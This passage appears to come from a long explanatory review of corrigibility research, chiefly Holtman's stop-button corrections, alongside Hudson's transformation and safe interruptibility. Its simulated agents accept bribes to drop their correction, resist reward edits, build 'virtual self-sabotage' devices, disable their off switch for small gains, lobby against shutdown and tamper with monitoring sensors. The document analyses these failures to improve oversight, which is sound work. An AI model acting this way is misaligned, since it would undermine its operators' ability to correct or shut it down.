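- **C2:** The score that a reward function gives to an event doesn't depend on which of the three functions the agent has stored.
- **C3:** The rest of the world behaves in the same way whichever of the three is stored.

C2 is easy to satisfy, and every reward function in the paper satisfies it. C3 requires that the contents of the agent's core affect the world only through the agent's actions. No real computer fully meets this requirement, but Holtman argues that engineers could get close enough that the difference wouldn't matter in practice. Both constraints come mostly from the notation, since a later version of the correction doesn't need them.

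Some form of C1 seems unavoidable. It is also the constraint closest to the original question, because it assumes that the agent keeps its reward function. The proof about R_S can't establish C1, because it shows only that the agent prefers the action without the edit when two actions are otherwise identical. C1 requires that preference to prevail in every situation, no matter what somebody offers for the edit or what else could cause one. Whether it does depends partly on how robustly people build the agent and partly on the society around it.

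### A weasel and a cat

Holtman describes two creatures that break C1. One, the Unstoppable Weasel, gets into the agent's core and chews the wiring until the reward function is scrambled. The agent would have an incentive to block such a process if it could, but by definition nothing can block the Weasel, so no agent is corrigible in a world that contains it.

The Bribal Cat appears just before step 3 and offers the agent extra petrol cars if it replaces f_c with zero. In the 15-step factory, at a lobbying power of 0.6, the agent refused a bribe of 4 cars and accepted one of 6. Its successor, which no longer had a correction, then lobbied for seven consecutive steps and delayed the press from the end of step 6 to the end of step 11.

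A small bribe is enough because under the agent's original reward function, which still contains f_c, a later press is no better or worse than an earlier one. By that function, the successor's only flaw is that it wastes a car each time it lobbies. Seven cars, discounted back to step 3, come to 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁷ ≈ 4.7, which lies between the two bribes. The calculation leaves out the five extra steps of petrol production, which go against the wishes of the people outside.

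The bribe can also change what the agent does before it accepts. With 6 cars on offer and a lobbying power of 1.5, the agent lobbied for an earlier press in its first two steps and took the bribe at step 3. The button was pressed at the end of that step, so the agent's successor could not delay the press. At a lobbying power of 2, the agent brought the press forward to the end of step 2 and never took the bribe. In both runs, it lobbied while f_c was still in place because it foresaw the offer.

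Holtman finds these preparations encouraging, because an agent that expects to lose its reward function tries to leave its successor in a position to score well on the original one. This partly protects the factory's output, but not the people's choice of when to press. Holtman leaves open whether a clever attacker could use such preparations to do harm, and suggests rewarding the agent for raising an alarm when it expects to lose its reward function.

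### Putting a price on every change

To make the agent harder to bribe, Holtman subtracted 10,000 points whenever the stored function at the end of a step differed from the one at the start. An ordinary button press doesn't trigger the penalty, since it leaves R in place. The agent then refused an offer of 5,004 cars and accepted one of 5,006. This fits the same arithmetic, because 10,000 points are worth 5,000 petrol cars and the wasted lobbying adds about 4.7 cars.

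A larger penalty would be a stronger deterrent, but it has side effects in a world more complex than the simulated one. The agent might put a large share of its resources into protecting its core from very unlikely events, such as a meteorite strike. The agent also becomes easier to threaten. Suppose an attacker threatens to alter the reward function unless the agent hands over two cars. Giving up the cars loses the agent 4 points, so it complies if it thinks there is more than a 0.04% chance that the attacker could and would carry out the threat.

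The penalty is also the same whether attackers or the agent's operators edit the code, so the agent accepts correction through the button but resists every other kind. If the operators found a mistake in R itself and tried to fix it by editing the code, the penalty of 10,000 would give the agent more reason to stop them.

### Sabotaging an imaginary factory

Holtman discovered another problem while trying to finish the proof of corrigibility. The proof needed C3, which raised the question of whether an agent could gain by making C3 false. It can, by building a device with a sensor that reads the reward function in the agent's core. If the sensor finds R_S there, the device slows or blocks the production of electric cars.

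In the real factory, this device never does anything. The agent stores the full reward function R both before and after the press, so the sensor never finds R_S stored by itself. The imaginary agent in the last term of f_c does store R_S by itself, so the device ruins its factory. That lowers the amount that f_c subtracts and raises the real agent's reward. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage.

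Suppose that in the endless factory, the device would halve the imaginary agent's production, from a value of 100 to 50. The value at the press then becomes 100 + 200 − 50 = 250, against 200 without the device. The extra 50 points make the agent want the press sooner. If the press is due at the end of the next step and one act of lobbying can bring it forward to the end of this one, the agent compares:

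- ten petrol cars: 20 + 0.9 × (20 + 0.9 × 250) = 240.5
- nine petrol cars and lobbying for an earlier press: 18 + 0.9 × 250 = 243

The agent therefore lobbies and is no longer indifferent to the button. The simulated agent also lobbied at every lobbying power tested. It could build the device at step 3, and without lobbying the button press would have come at the end of step 6.

| Lobbying power | Acts of lobbying for an earlier press | Button press |
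|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | end of step 5 |
| 0.7 | 3 | end of step 4 |
| 0.8 | 3 | end of step 4 |
| 1.0 | 2 | end of step 4 |
| 1.5 | 2 | end of step 3 |

This is the reverse of the heavy-machinery problem, where machines that ignore the button cause equal losses for the real agent and the imaginary one, so the losses cancel. The sabotage device causes a loss only for the imaginary agent, so the real agent gains.

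One defence is to make the device impossible to build, or at least not worth building. After the press, an agent with R and an agent with R_S behave identically, so the sensor has to read the core to distinguish them. Engineers could shield the core, surround the shield with generators of electromagnetic noise, sound and other disturbances, and penalise the agent for letting anything enter the surrounding zone. The sensor would then work so poorly that building it would take more resources than the agent could gain.

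Holtman doesn't consider this a satisfying solution. An agent with a flawed understanding of physics might design a sensor that could never work in reality but works in its own model of the world. That would be enough, because the sabotage only has to succeed in the agent's calculation.

### A correction that gives the sensor nothing to read

The alternative is to change the imaginary factory. The improved correction function, f_cT, uses imaginary agents that store the same function as the real one and merely act on a different one. Two substitution rules define them. T_N replaces R with R'_N, T_S replaces R with R_S, and both leave any other function as it is. An agent under the rule T_S therefore has R in its core but behaves as if it had R_S. The new correction is

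f_cT(r x) = V^TN(R'_N, r x) − V^TS(R_S, r x)

where the superscripts show which rule governs the imaginary agent's actions. A sensor aimed at the core now finds R in the real factory and in both imaginary ones. It has no difference to respond to, and the agent has no reason to build the device.

Holtman proved that the agent with f_cT acts on R'_N before the press and on R_S afterward, in the sense given by the two rules. The proof no longer needs C2 or C3, only a new version of C1 called CC1, which assumes that the real agent and both imaginary agents always take actions that leave R in the core. Holtman compares this to reducing the attack surface in computer security, because an adversary, or the agent itself, has fewer assumptions it could make false.

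The proof that the agent protects R_S is for f_c, however, and the same steps give a weaker result for f_cT. After the earlier edit, a petrol car scores 2 instead of −2 once people have pressed the button. The core then stores the edited function, R⁺, which doesn't match R in either rule. Both rules leave R⁺ unchanged, so both imaginary agents keep building petrol cars, as the real successor does.

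| Correction | Edit | Real earnings by R_S | First term of the correction | Term subtracted | Value at the press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f_c | no | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| f_c | yes | −200 | 200 | 100 | −100 |
| f_cT | no | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| f_cT | yes | −200 | 200 | −200 | 200 |

With f_cT, the subtracted term falls along with the real earnings, which cancels the agent's loss and leaves it indifferent to the edit. It still resists some other changes. If the edited successor would build nothing after the press, all three terms would be zero, and the agent would lose the 200 points it could otherwise expect. But it has no reason to refuse an edit that keeps the petrol line running.

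Each version of the correction therefore has a different weakness. If the imaginary agent has a clean copy of R_S, the real agent has a reason to preserve R_S, but a sabotage device has something to detect. An imaginary agent that stores whatever the real one stores defeats the device, but then the real agent is again compensated for this kind of edit.

None of this contradicts Holtman's proof for f_cT, because Holtman assumes preservation in CC1. When the agent gains nothing from the edit, the tie-breaking rule keeps R in place. An offer of a single petrol car would be enough to make the agent choose the edit, unless the designers also add the penalty for changes, with its side effects. Holtman lists as an open problem how the f_cT agent behaves in worlds where CC1 fails.

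## Checking what the correction neglects and which incentives it leaves

Even if the agent still has its correction function when somebody presses the button, it has spent every earlier step working for its normal goal, with little reason to prepare for the new one. The correction cancels only what the agent would gain or lose from the change of goal, so any other advantage of pressing or disabling the button still gives the agent a reason to do so.

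### What the agent expects

The corrected agent can still expect someone to press the button, and this forecast changes its behaviour in some corner cases. For example, the agent that foresaw a bribe lobbied for an early press, which would make no sense if it expected no press. Holtman often says that the agent decides as if nobody will press the button, but warns that this description is inexact for the same reason.

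The agent is better described as expecting the press but planning as if its goal will stay the same. For example, Armstrong and O'Rourke describe an agent that receives a fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads. It will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet can't lower its reward. An agent certain of tails would bet the same way, so they call this "effective disbelief".

Holtman's agent would bet against a button press at any odds for some stakes but not others. In the factory that never closes, suppose a bookmaker gives the agent one extra petrol car if nobody presses the button this step, but takes away one of its production lines if somebody does. If the stake is the petrol line, the agent's decision depends on the odds. Its value at the press equals V_N, the value an agent with the normal goal would have from there, and losing the petrol line lowers V_N from 200 to 100. If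 the stake is the electric line, V_N stays at 200, so the agent accepts the bet however likely the press is, even though losing would leave it with nothing useful to build after the press.

### Investing in the wrong line

Holtman gave the agent a chance to stop production for one step and improve the petrol line, so that it could build 20 cars a step instead of 10. People were due to press the button at the end of step 6. The agent made the investment whether the chance came at step 3, 4, 5 or 6. At step 6, it gave up 10 cars for an improvement it never used, because people pressed the button before the improved line had built anything.

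In the endless factory, the agent would value carrying on at 20 + 0.9 × 200 = 200 and improving the line at 0 + 0.9 × 400 = 360. The 400 comes from an imaginary factory that builds petrol cars forever, and the correction function credits the agent with that factory's earnings.

The agent also underinvests in electric cars. In another simulation, it could stop production at step 3 to increase electric output from ten cars a step. It refused when the new output would be 15 or 20 cars a step, and accepted at 25 and above. By the normal goal, 20 electric cars are worth only as much as the ten petrol cars it can already build. But doubling electric output would have been worth more than 35 points after the press, even discounted back to step 3, and stopping production would have lost only 20. At 25, the improvement is worthwhile by the normal goal too, and the agent starts building electric cars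 three steps before anyone asks for them.

Holtman accepts this loss of foresight as a drawback of the design. An agent that prepared for the press because it cared about its own rewards afterward would also have a reason to change the timing. As Holtman notes in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), a designer can easily make an agent indifferent by deleting all of its rewards. It is harder to make the agent indifferent while keeping it useful.

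The correction can similarly make an agent less curious. In a 2019 discussion thread, *New paper*, Holtman considers an agent that notices people may be planning to press the button. It has no reason to find out why unless its normal goal happens to reward such research. This protects the people, since knowing their motives would help an agent that wanted to lobby them, but it also means the factory agent won't investigate why they object to petrol cars.

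### One car to save the electric line

Holtman next added a process that would disable the electric line at step 10 unless the agent built one car fewer at step 3. The uncorrected agent, which lobbies to delay the button press but plans for what happens after it, built one car fewer. The agent with f_c did not, so although it switched to electric cars at step 7, as it should, it built them for only three steps and then stood idle for the rest of the run.

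The correction compensates the agent for the loss of the electric line, as it does for other damage to the world outside the agent. In the endless factory, electric production is worth 27.1 if it lasts three steps and 100 if the line survives, but the value at the press is 200 either way. The agent therefore gains nothing by saving the line, and it loses 2 points for the missing petrol car.

Holtman's remedy is the safety term g, which had been zero until now. The new version is

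g_c(x) = −10,000 if V_S(x) < 5, and 0 otherwise

where V_S(x) is what an agent with only the shutdown goal could earn from situation x. A working electric line earns 10 in a single step, so it clears the threshold of 5 even at the end of a run. A disabled line earns nothing. The first penalty would come at step 10, and seven steps earlier it counts as a loss of 0.9⁷ × 10,000 ≈ 4,783 points. With g_c added, the agent gave up the car and built electric cars to the end.

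The agent can't escape the penalty by hastening the press, because its compensation also includes the penalty. The penalty is part of R'_N, which f_c uses to calculate what the imaginary petrol factory would earn. If the penalty stopped at the press, the agent would have a reason to make the press happen sooner.

The term serves a sixth condition, which Holtman added to the five from Soares and colleagues. This condition requires the agent to have an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators (the equipment it acts through) that it needs for shutdown behaviour to be at least minimally successful. The incentive doesn't extend beyond minimal success. If a fault in the endless factory cut electric production from ten cars a step to one, V_S would fall from 100 to 10, which is still above the threshold, so the agent wouldn't give up a single petrol car to prevent the fault.

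### Helpers that keep building

A corrected agent may also leave something running that it can't stop. Holtman let the agent build a second assembly line that is run by a sub-agent and can make only petrol cars. There are two kinds of sub-agent, which take the same resources to build. One stops one step after the main agent sends it a signal, while the other ignores signals and builds petrol cars forever.

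| Design | Sub-agent it builds | Lobbies for delay | Sends the stop signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | stoppable | yes | just before the press |
| f_c | either kind | no | after the press, if it can |
| f_c and g_c | stoppable | no | after the press |
| 90% of f_c | stoppable | a little | after the press |

With f_c alone, the agent is indifferent to the unstoppable line, for the same reason that it was indifferent to the dying electric line. Adding g_c changes the agent's choice. In the endless factory, an unstoppable petrol line loses 20 points a step under the shutdown goal, while the main line earns 10 from electric cars. V_S is then −100, far below the threshold, compared with 80 when the line is stoppable.

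The figure is 80 rather than 100 because the second line builds ten more petrol cars while the signal takes effect. The uncorrected agent avoids this by sending the signal a step early. The corrected agents wait for the button press because f_c compensates them for the 20 points.

The last design in the table applies only nine tenths of the correction, so the agent still cares somewhat about what happens after the press. The agent's value at the press is 0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 80 = 368 with a stoppable second line and 0.9 × 400 − 0.1 × 100 = 350 with an unstoppable one, so it builds the stoppable one. But 368 is less than the 400 it would have without a press, and the difference is enough to bring back some lobbying. A designer using this method has to trade one condition against another.

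None of these designs handles a sub-agent that makes only petrol engines. The shutdown reward counts cars but not engines, so the engine line doesn't change V_S. As a result, g_c stays at zero and no agent has a reason to make the line stoppable.

Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer stoppable sub-agents anyway, because an agent in an unpredictable world will often need to give its helpers new tasks. Society could strengthen this preference by making components with a built-in stop function always cheaper. Stoppable sub-agents would give the main agent a way to stop the engine line, but no reason to do so. After the button is pressed, stopping the engine line still earns nothing under R_S, unless the line uses up something that electric cars need.

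Holtman also considers penalising any unstoppable sub-agent that the agent originally created. The designer would then have to define "created" and "stopped" without loopholes. Suppose the agent founded and subsidises a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines. After a press of the stop button, the agent would probably end the subsidy, but it isn't clear that it should disband the club or stop the members from starting another with their own money. Holtman suggests using something like property rights, so that "stop" applies only to the parts of the world the agent owns.

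### Small gains from touching the button

The correction makes the press itself worth nothing to the agent, so a very small side benefit can decide whether the agent touches the button. Holtman gave the agent with f_c two new actions at step 3, one that presses the button and one that disables it for good. Either action multiplied that step's car production by the same factor:

| Production factor | What the agent does |
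|---|---|
| 0.98 or 0.99 | leaves the button alone |
| 1.00 | is indifferent between all three options |
| 1.01 or 1.02 | presses or disables the button, with no preference between the two |

The agent will disable its own off switch for a gain of 0.2 points, the value of a tenth of a car, or one per cent of a step's production. A loss of 0.2 points is also enough to deter it from doing so. Holtman therefore recommends building the agent and the button so that reaching the button always takes substantial resources, which he thinks is typically not very difficult.

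This protection has to hold for every route to the button, including ones the engineers didn't think of. It also fails if the normal goal rewards touching the button. g_c doesn't help, because it measures what an agent with the shutdown goal could earn, and disabling the button doesn't change that amount.

### A gamble with a button-pressing arm

Soares and colleagues worried about an agent that arranges for bad luck to trigger its button, and Holtman simulated a case of this. At step 3, the agent can build a small mechanical arm and gamble that step's production. If it wins, it makes 20 cars instead of 10. If it loses, it makes none and the arm presses the button. The arm takes no resources, and Holtman switched off lobbying.

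| Chance of winning | No correction | Correction of Soares and colleagues | f_c and g_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | refuses | gambles | refuses |
| 0.4 | refuses | gambles | refuses |
| 0.5 | refuses | gambles | indifferent |
| 0.6 | refuses | gambles | gambles |
| 0.7 | gambles | gambles | gambles |

The uncorrected agent is cautious because losing the gamble brings the press forward from the end of step 6 to the end of step 3. The agent then loses a discounted 9 + 8.1 + 7.3 = 24.4 points, on top of the missing cars, because three steps of petrol production are replaced with electric. The gamble is worth it only if the chance of winning is above about 0.69.

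Under the correction of Soares and colleagues, the agent exploits the "no press" condition. The button stays unpressed only if the agent wins, so when it loses and the button is pressed, the formula credits it as if it had won. The agent therefore gambles even when its chance of winning is 0.3, making six cars on average instead of the ten it would make without gambling. It also prefers having the arm, because the arm presses the button after a loss and so triggers the compensation.

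With f_c, the agent ignores the arm and considers only the odds. With a 0.6 chance of winning, gambling yields an average of 12 cars rather than ten, so the agent gambles, and its own device presses the button four times in ten. Holtman acknowledges that this fails the third condition, which forbids an incentive to cause a press. The failure is milder than the older correction's because the agent has no use for the arm. If building the arm took resources and the agent could gamble without it, the agent would not build it.

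### Is an indifferent agent corrigible?

Holtman concludes that the agent with f_c and g_c meets all six conditions if the earlier constraints hold, the world isn't actively hostile and engineers protect the button. The support is uneven. Proofs cover the first and fifth conditions, that the agent acts on R_S after the press and on R'_N before it. The second and third depend on making the button hard to reach. The fourth depends partly on whether agents will want helpers that can be stopped, as Holtman expects, and an argument backed by simulations supports the sixth.

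Two AI safety researchers objected online to the paper's abstract, which describes a safety layer that adds corrigibility to arbitrarily advanced agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, had not yet read the paper and said only that the abstract's claims were very large and needed careful checking. Alex Turner had read about six pages and gave a fuller argument, but stressed that he was criticizing the abstract and not judging the paper's contributions as a whole.

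Turner's main point was that Holtman calls an agent corrigible when it has a formal property that might correspond to corrigible behaviour in some situations. Turner uses the word for a way of thinking in which the agent has no incentive to control people or avoid deactivation, and defers to them because it knows that its own motives may be flawed beyond repair. Indifference to a button may be necessary for this, but Turner didn't think it was sufficient.

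Holtman replied that the abstract claims only that the layer works as intended, meaning that it produces the listed properties under stated conditions, though some risk remains. Holtman had assumed readers would connect the word with the 2015 list, but later found that people used it in many different ways and largely stopped using it in technical papers. In the 2019 thread, Holtman had already distinguished "button-corrigibility", the subject of the proofs, from the corrigibility of an agent that learns people's preferences, and called them independent safety layers that an agent should ideally combine.

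Turner has the better case about the word "corrigible", and the 2015 paper supports it. Before listing their five conditions, Soares and colleagues describe a corrigible agent more broadly. Among other things, it should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least tell its programmers about them. Suppose the factory's button breaks and repairing it would take one petrol car. A broken button changes neither V_N nor V_S, so the agent with f_c and g_c would lose 2 points by repairing it and gain nothing. It would therefore leave the button broken, and it would have no reason to report the fault if reporting took any effort.

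Turner also doubted that designers could specify the button press, asking how an agent that receives only a 0 or a 1 from the button could tell a person pressing it from a rock falling on it. Holtman answered that the agent doesn't need to. Any press stops it, because no learned system for telling people from rocks would be reliable enough in every emergency.

This is a sensible choice for an emergency stop. A falling rock could cause an unnecessary halt, but an agent that ignored rocks might mistake a person for one and fail to stop. However, a press by the agent's own mechanical arm also counts as legitimate, and in the gamble the agent takes advantage of this. Both R_S and g_c also rely on the agent's count of electric and petrol cars, and Holtman's proofs assume that the counting works. Holtman mentions that an object resembling a car could fool the sensors, but treats the problem as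 out of scope.

Turner added that real advanced systems would probably be much messier than the agents in the proofs and might not maximise any explicit utility function. Holtman answered that people should avoid building systems that rebuild their own reasoning from the ground up. They should also test an agent under the conditions in which it will work, then keep those conditions stable with physical barriers and human overseers willing to use the off switch. Turner objected that people might not survive the testing. Holtman's approach is ordinary safety engineering and could well reduce the risk in a car factory, but it gives much less support to a claim about arbitrarily advanced agents because it relies on people being able to confine the agent.

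Neither Turner nor Holtman knew how to mathematically express the deference that Turner wanted, and Holtman chose indifference partly because it can be formalised. Later designs try to cover more of what indifference leaves out. For example, Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent separate objectives for deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible and telling the truth. Holtman also found a case in which an agent that provably meets all six conditions still does some "lobbying for other reasons".

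## Extending the correction to repeated goal updates and to agents that learn

So far the factory agent has faced one press of one button, and it has known exactly how its world works. Real operators would probably have to correct a goal many times, and a real agent would have to learn about its surroundings while it acts.

### A terminal for uploading goals

In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) replaced the button with an input terminal, which authorised people can use to upload a new reward function whenever they find a flaw in the old one. The agent maximises a fixed outer function, which reads the latest upload and adds a reward each time the upload changes.

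Without the correction, the terminal would be dangerous because the agent could raise its score by uploading a function that gives an enormous reward for everything, or by manipulating people into uploading one.

Let i be the reward function that the terminal sends now and p the one it sent a step earlier. For a step that takes the rest of the world from x to x′, the agent's reward is

R = i(x, x′) + V_p − V_i

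Here V_p is the value, from the present situation onward, of an agent that will pursue p forever, and V_i is the same for i. If nobody has uploaded anything new, p and i are identical and the last two terms cancel. After an upload, these terms compensate the agent in the same way that f_c compensated the factory agent for a single button press.

In the factory that never closes, switching to the electric goal adds the same correction of 100 as before. If people later upload the petrol goal again, the correction is 100 − 200 = −100. The agent expected 100 from electric cars and now expects 200 − 100 = 100, so it gains nothing by encouraging the reversal. Holtman points out that the agent won't interfere with such a reversal even if it worsens global warming, because the design leaves these decisions to people.

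### What Holtman proved about the terminal

One theorem states that at every step the agent takes exactly the action that an agent with the current goal would take if that goal could never change. The proof shows by induction that the agent's value is always V_p. Suppose this holds one step from now. By then, today's i will be the previous upload, so the agent's future is worth V_i whatever people upload in the meantime. An action is therefore worth

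i(x, x′) + V_p − V_i + γ · V_i(x′)

on average over the possible x′. As with f_c, the two middle terms don't affect which action is best, so the agent acts as if it will pursue i forever. They change the value of that action from V_i to V_p, which is what the induction needed. Apart from the usual conditions for endless runs, the proof requires only that the terminal report the previous upload correctly.

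The other theorem is that the agent acts the same way in two worlds that differ only in who controls the terminal, such as one where a careful committee chooses the uploads and one where somebody tosses a coin. The theorem requires that signals inside the agent's core affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions.

In simulations of the 25-step factory, this agent behaved like the one with f_c. It never lobbied, and it still planned as if petrol cars would always be wanted, which Holtman calls "bureaucratic blindness". A government agency may likewise keep granting solar panel subsidies until a new policy takes effect, even if its officials know that the grants don't work.

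Repeated updates also make it harder to keep the agent ready for its next goal. The earlier safety term, g_c, penalised the agent for losing the ability to build electric cars, but when people can keep changing the goal through a terminal, nobody knows which goal will come next. Holtman therefore suggests choosing a wide range of possible goals, calculating how well the agent could pursue each one, and penalising the agent whenever any of these values falls too low. People can also revise the list of goals through the terminal.

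### Lobbying for other reasons

Holtman then found an example factory in which this agent does lobby. If the factory keeps making petrol cars for three steps after people upload the electric goal, they conclude that something is broken, attack the factory and permanently disable its petrol line. The agent can lobby to delay both the update and the attack.

In the real run the attack never happens, because the agent switches to electric cars at once. It happens only in the calculation of V_p, where an imaginary agent goes on building petrol cars after the update. In the endless factory, three steps of petrol followed by electric cars forever are worth 20 + 18 + 16.2 + 0.729 × 100 = 127.1 by the petrol goal, well short of 200. If the update is due at the end of this step, one act of lobbying delays it by a step, and nothing can delay the attack, the agent compares:

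- ten petrol cars: 20 + 0.9 × 127.1 = 134.4
- nine petrol cars and lobbying for delay: 18 + 0.9 × 134.4 = 139.0

The correction makes the agent indifferent to the signal from the terminal, as intended, but the agent still lobbies because it cares about the attack it expects to follow the update.

If lobbying also delays the attack, the imaginary agent builds ten cars a step for two steps, then nine a step forever while lobbying, so V_p rises to 183.8. The two options are then worth 185.4 and 184.9, and the real agent no longer lobbies.

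The simulation had the same pattern. The agent lobbied at powers from 0.4 to 0.8, but not at 0.3 or below, where lobbying achieves too little, or at 1 or above. Holtman finds it encouraging that the payment suppresses lobbying better as the agent becomes more powerful. But the powerful agent stops lobbying only because it calculates that it could hold off angry people later, which is less reassuring. In *New paper*, the 2020 discussion thread about this design, Holtman guesses that a better payment exists but would have to use specific features of the agent's surroundings.

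### An agent that has to learn how its world works

Holtman also designed a version that starts with little or no knowledge. It records what it observes and does, fits a predictive model to the record, and uses the model both to plan a fixed number of steps ahead and to calculate the correction terms.

The agent's designers built the separation between the terminal's signals and the rest of the world into the form of its model, so the agent is indifferent to the terminal from its first step, even if its predictions are still random. Most safety properties can't hold that early. For example, a robot can't reliably avoid breaking a vase before it has learned what breaks vases.

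The guarantee covers the choices the agent makes given its model, however wrong that model is. Holtman imagines an agent that has learned to expect a large penalty if one of its robots enters the building that houses its core. The agent has never seen how the alarm responds to a robot with pink polka dots, and it wrongly predicts only a 0.027% chance of an alarm per step. So it paints a robot this way, sends it in to inject false car counts, and wrecks its own software, including the safety layer. Engineers could estimate the risk of this mistake with simulations. Holtman expects more trouble with errors such as making a change to the production line that causes the factory to explode 20 minutes later.

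Holtman adds, without proof, that the agent would behave the same way if it never learned to predict the terminal and instead assumed that the current signal would continue.

### Planning in a world where the goal never changes

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* turns this assumption into a design method. The agent learns a model of its surroundings and makes a deliberately inaccurate copy for planning. In the copy, the reward function that the terminal currently sends scores every future step, whatever happens to the terminal. The agent finds the best action in the copy and performs it in the real world. At the next step, it makes a new copy with whatever function the terminal then sends.

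In Holtman's example, an agent can either make ten paperclips or type in a reward function that gives 10^10000 points per step. An agent that plans with an accurate model types in the new function, and would fight people for the terminal even if it had only a 1% chance of winning. A counterfactual planner makes paperclips because it scores its future with the paperclip function, which gives nothing for typing.

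Holtman states that this agent behaves exactly like the corrected agent. This is because, by the first theorem about the terminal, the corrected agent already acts as if its current goal will never change. In the endless factory, the counterfactual planner reaches the same figures as the corrected agent without a correction term, so its reward no longer contains its own expected value. An engineer can also check directly whether the agent is indifferent to a signal. It is indifferent if any other process could generate that signal in the planning copy without changing the agent's expected utility.

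In effect, the counterfactual planner ignores changes of goal, like the agents that accept any correction but also any attack. The equivalence is therefore limited. Holtman's 2019 agent had its reward function inside its modelled world and a reason to guard it against most edits, while the later designs treat the core as unalterable. If a learned model includes the core's hardware, the planner is mostly indifferent to what happens to that hardware, and might tear out parts to reach the register that counts paperclips.

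Holtman proposes penalties to deter tampering. A cap on the reward for each step limits the total gain from tampering to some amount B. Sensors around the core trigger a penalty of 200B if anything enters. A plan with a 99% chance of fooling the sensors then has an expected penalty of 2B, twice the most it could gain.

Engineers can also install a decoy button behind similar sensors and make it worth more than B. An agent that finds an easy way past the sensors should press the decoy first, which shuts the agent down. The planning copy doesn't contain this shutdown, so the agent has no reason to disable the mechanism beforehand.

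Some lobbying also remains. The people in the planning copy have a terminal that does nothing, and the agent may predict that they will attack it. Editing the copy to give them powerful weapons would discourage many agents from starting a fight, but Holtman warns that it could make this agent more dangerous. An agent that plans to threaten people into making paperclips may also predict that the threats will work better if it blocks the stop button first.

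### Interruptions that leave no trace in what an agent learns

The agents in both designs plan with an explicit model, but many reinforcement learning programs instead learn the value of each action directly from experience. In *New paper*, Holtman warns that the correction could backfire in such a program. A Q-learning agent repeats actions that led to high rewards before, so it might undo or block updates to return to familiar situations.

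In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied a narrower problem, in which people temporarily override the agent's actions but don't change its goal. They wanted an agent that doesn't learn to avoid or seek interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates their definition. At step t, a separate interruption policy can take control with a probability that depends on θ_t. This number grows toward 1, so that the agent eventually responds to interruptions, but slowly enough that it can still learn from uninterrupted steps. The agent is safely interruptible if, in the limit, the policy it learns would be optimal without interruptions.

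Suppose a robot can enter a corridor where its best next move is worth 10. Half the time, a supervisor makes it choose a move worth 0 instead. Q-learning values the corridor by the best next move, so with a discount factor of 0.9 its estimate approaches 9 however often the supervisor steps in. Sarsa uses the move the robot actually makes, so its estimate approaches 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If a detour that avoids the supervisor is worth 6, Sarsa learns to take the detour, while Q-learning still learns to take the corridor.

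Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it learns from an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the supervisor imposed. The Virtual Sarsa that Langlois and Everitt tested already includes this small change.

The results hold in the limit of learning and require the agent to keep exploring, so they don't rule out that the agent avoids interruption while it is still learning. They also depend on how people interrupt the agent. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) distinguishes overriding the agent's action from forcing the agent to stay where it is. When the agent is forced to stay, it still chooses "forward" and learns that "forward" doesn't move it, so even a Q-learning agent has a reason to disable the off switch.

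### An agent that could refuse but doesn't

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) lets the agent reject updates, which the other designs try to prevent. Each action includes a choice to accept or reject any update that arrives during that step, and rejecting takes no resources. An agent with an ordinary goal would then have no reason to lobby against updates, because it could reject them. Hudson rewards the agent for doing what it would do if it were going to reject updates, and adds a small bonus for accepting them.

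A goal, G, consists of a reward function and a discount factor. Let Q_G(s, a, reject) be the total discounted reward that the agent would expect under G if it took action a in situation s, rejected any update, and afterwards acted as G recommends. The transformed goal has a discount factor of zero, so the agent cares only about its immediate reward, which is

- Q_G(s, a, reject) + δ if it accepts updates
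- Q_G(s, a, reject) if it rejects them

where δ is any positive number. The agent cares only about the present step, but the prediction that forms its reward covers the whole future. Like Holtman's payment, it makes the reward depend on the value function of an agent with a simpler goal.

In the endless factory, suppose that an update to the electric goal is due at the end of this step, one act of lobbying would delay it by a step, and δ is 1:

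| Action | Value under the petrol goal | Reward under the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ten petrol cars, reject the update | 200 | 200 |
| Ten petrol cars, accept the update | 110 | 201 |
| Nine petrol cars and lobbying, reject | 198 | 198 |
| Nine petrol cars and lobbying, accept | 198 | 199 |

Lobbying is worth 198 in both rows of the middle column because it keeps the update from arriving in this step, and the agent could reject it in the next step. The agent builds ten cars under either goal, but it refuses the update under the petrol goal and accepts it under the transformed goal. After accepting, the agent has whatever goal people have chosen, so they must transform that goal too if they want to be able to update it later.

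### The theorem and its assumptions

Under Hudson's definition, a goal is corrigible if the same actions would be best even if updates sent through the proper channel left the goal unchanged. This must hold for any set of situations in which the updates are supposed to have no effect. The ordinary petrol goal fails this test if the agent can't refuse updates. Lobbying is best, by 117 to 110, when the update takes effect, but building ten cars is best, by 200 to 198, when it doesn't.

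Hudson proved that the transformation makes every "basic" goal corrigible. A goal is basic if it gives no reward merely for keeping or changing the goal. The proof uses the fact that the agent looks only at its immediate reward, which depends on what would happen if it rejected updates. An agent that rejects updates keeps its goal anyway, so guaranteeing that the goal will survive doesn't change the rewards or the best action.

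The theorem also guarantees that the agent loses no performance before the first update signal. This assumes that the world responds only to the agent's actions, not to its goal. People might break this assumption by cooperating more readily with a corrigible agent, but Hudson notes that this would probably help the agent.

Hudson's agent strictly prefers accepting updates to rejecting them, whereas Holtman's is indifferent, but this preference covers only that choice. If disabling the terminal earned 0.2 extra points of car production, Hudson's agent would disable it, just as the agent with f_c disabled its button for the same gain. Hudson therefore wants operators to ensure that the agent would lose utility by disrupting the update channel. The transformed agent would also stop production to improve a petrol line that it is about to abandon, because its predictions assume that it will reject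 the update. The transformation gives it no reason to keep people informed or to make shutdown harmless, which Hudson leaves to the original goal.

A reward function can take the situation as input, and the situation includes the agent's goal, so the function might end up taking itself as an input. Hudson describes two ways to prevent endless recursion. The function can take a physical or numerical description of the goal instead of the goal itself. Alternatively, the designer can build reward functions in levels, where the lowest level takes only the outside world as input and the next can take only functions from the level below.

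### Paying the agent before it acts

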